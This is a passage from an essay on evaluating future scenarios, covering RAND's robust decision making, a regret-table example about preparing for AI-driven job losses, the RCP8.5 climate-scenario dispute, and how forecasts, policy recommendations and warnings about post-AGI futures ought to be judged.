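Six factors were uncertain, but a combination of three accounted for the failures. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. The agency could then compare remedies. The plan failed in only about 30 futures if the agency took the same first steps but checked supply and demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large. The agency chose this approach along with more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which reduced the failures to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that even some customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan.

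The conditions that cause the original plan to fail are more informative than the number of failures. The 120 failures don't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because the count depends on which futures the analysts included. A sample with more wet years would have produced fewer failures.

RAND also used the method in 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money because they assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. With almost any share other than zero, the two agencies would have concluded that the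 guarantee would save taxpayers money.

### A small example with job losses

The same reasoning can be applied without a computer to a post-AGI question. Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for AI taking people's jobs. The table gives illustrative costs, which include the payments and the damage to the economy.

| Plan | Few jobs lost | Many jobs lost, unemployment figures rise at once | Many jobs lost, unemployment figures rise late |
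|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Pay everyone an income now | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Prepare the payments and start them when unemployment passes 8% | 1 | 3 | 12 |

A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best plan for that future. Changing nothing has a regret of 17 in the middle column (20 − 3), and paying everyone now has a regret of 8 if few jobs disappear. The third plan's regret is never more than 4, so a cautious government might choose it without knowing how likely each future is.

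The third plan does worst when the official figures are late, as they are in the Citrini memo. The government could also watch payrolls. If that reduced the cost in the last column from 12 to 4, the plan's largest regret would be 1. The memo's detail about late figures would then have been useful to this government, even if the rest of its story was very unlikely.

The probability of large job losses still matters. If the two kinds of job loss are equally likely, even the improved plan has a lower expected cost than changing nothing only when the chance of large job losses is above about 6%. Someone confident that the chance is 1% would be right to change nothing.

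### The dispute over RCP8.5

RCP8.5 was one of four pathways that climate modellers used for the IPCC's fifth assessment report. In it, greenhouse gases and other human influences add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. Carbon dioxide emissions triple over the century and coal use grows fivefold. Its creators meant it as a worst case. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it came from around the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without new climate policy.

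Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. In a January 2020 article in *Nature*, Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome.

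Some replies discussed the effect of making this criticism. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, pointed out that an opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on a similar article by Hausfather. This might be a reason to phrase the criticism carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the criticism was correct. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but found the change "not very substantive".

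Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the RCP8.5 scenario itself. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* summarises their case. RCP8.5 matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1%, and they considered it the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Shorter periods matter more for many decisions, so they concluded that if RCP8.5 didn't exist, "we'd have to create it". In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), they wrote that it was neither problematic nor misleading.

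Both sides had a point, because they had different decisions in mind. An engineer designing a bridge to last until 2050 needs a scenario that is about right until then, even if its coal use in 2090 is absurd. Someone estimating the damage in 2100 needs the later decades to be plausible too. But the match with past emissions was weak support for those decades, when most of the scenario's extra coal burning takes place.

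In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues said that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, were implausible. They cited cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. The table uses figures from Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

| | SSP5-8.5 | New "High" scenario | New "Medium" scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | about 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
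| Warming by 2100 (central estimate) | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

Schweizer had found very carbon-intensive futures internally consistent. That finding doesn't conflict with the new judgement, because cheap solar panels make such a future harder to believe but not self-contradictory.

Only part of the drop in projected warming from RCP8.5 to the Medium scenario reflects progress. The older scenarios without new climate policy averaged about 3.5°C of warming, against about 2.8°C in an early version of Medium, so Hausfather and colleagues estimate that policy and technology have lowered expected warming by around 0.7°C. The remaining 1°C or so of the drop exists because RCP8.5 was never the expected outcome.

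Van Vuuren and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the new scenarios, because the available methods depend on judgements that many of their peers don't share. They admit that plausibility is subjective too. They set the High scenario "as high as plausible" and expect people to consider it less likely than the middle scenarios, but leave estimating the likelihoods to later research.

They also openly made one assumption they know to be unrealistic, to keep the scenarios useful. In all the new scenarios, climate change does no harm to farming, economic growth or anything else people do. They call the scenarios plausible on condition that there is no such harm, a condition that matters most for High. Other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate that harm, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it.

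That openness hasn't prevented misreadings. After RCP8.5's retirement, President Trump posted that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". In September, a *New York Times* opinion piece co-written by Hausfather called the new scenarios "forecasts". In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) objected that the scenarios were not forecasts and accused the piece's writers of bringing RCP8.5 back under another name. Pielke's *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026) examines the new worst case, starting from a 1995 argument that the carbon released per unit of energy had been falling since 1900 without any climate policy.

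RCP8.5 may still be useful for some purposes. In the High scenario, warming continues after 2100 and by 2150 reaches roughly the level RCP8.5 projected for the end of this century. A planner deciding where to put a port meant to last 150 years could reasonably test the design against that much warming.

### Where each standard can mislead

People find familiar futures more plausible. When modellers published the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 in 2011, global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and there were hardly any electric cars. A century of growing coal use seemed easier to believe than solar power cheap enough to prevent it. But a careful reviewer could have seen how solar power might become cheap, because subsidies in Germany and Japan had already led to larger factories and lower prices. Reviewers of post-AGI scenarios should similarly ask what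 would cause an event, rather than how much it resembles the past.

Usefulness has the opposite weakness, because almost any scenario can be called useful. Suppose someone warns that an AI will cause a billion-dollar loss unless the government spends $1 on a device. The device is worth buying if the chance that the warning is right is above one in a billion, and nobody can show that the chance is lower. But someone else can just as easily claim that the device would cause the disaster. Without evidence for either mechanism, the government has no reason to prefer one claim to the other. A useful scenario must therefore still be somewhat plausible, and its author should be able to name the decision it would improve.

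A probability can look more reliable than it is, particularly when it comes from a model with many adjustable settings. People can also keep quoting it after it becomes outdated, as happened with AI 2027's dates.

Whatever the standard, a persuasive scenario can change behaviour before anyone has checked it. Investors sold shares within days of the Citrini memo. RCP8.5's influence built up more slowly, and Pielke argues that its misuse grew because nobody corrected the early mistakes. Reviewing a scenario before publication helps, but its authors also need to correct misuse afterwards.

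A warning may also prevent the future it describes. If governments had cut emissions because RCP8.5 frightened them, the scenario would look wrong today because the warning had worked. It is therefore unfair to judge a warning only by whether it came true. But people can also claim that a bad warning prevented the outcome, so anyone who makes this claim should show that people acted on the warning and that their actions made the difference.

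### Forecasts, recommendations and warnings

A forecast scenario should be judged on probability, at least for its main claims. A probability for the whole story would be close to zero and of little use to readers. For AI 2027, the most useful probabilities would be the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 and the chance that superintelligence follows within a year. Many readers mistook the story's date for the authors' median forecast, much as others mistook RCP8.5 for business as usual. A sentence at the top giving the chance of AGI by 2027 would have made that mistake less likely.

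In a prescriptive scenario, the odds of adoption matter less than how much a campaign could change them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign could raise the chance of Plan A from 5% to 6%, and Plan A is worth 100. The campaign's expected benefit is 1. If the same campaign could instead raise the chance of strong domestic regulation from 30% to 35%, and that is worth 40, the expected benefit is 2. The campaign would then do more good by backing the less ambitious policy, even though Plan A is worth more. Kokotajlo's reasons for starting with domestic regulation are similar.

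A recommendation should also work reasonably well in futures other than the one in the story. Writing a policy out as a story can show where it fails along one path. Robust decision making would test Plan A along many paths, including one in which the United States withdraws in 2033 and one in which China hides a data centre. Davidson's "dry tinder" objection is the kind of result this testing could produce, since it implies that Plan A may do worse than no plan if the deal collapses late.

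A warning should be judged by its usefulness for decisions, provided it describes a credible mechanism. The author should name a precaution, estimate its cost and give the lowest probability at which it would be worth taking. In the job-loss example, that probability was about 6%. One reader might give the Citrini memo's slump a 10% chance and another 50%, but given the costs in that example, both should want the government to prepare.
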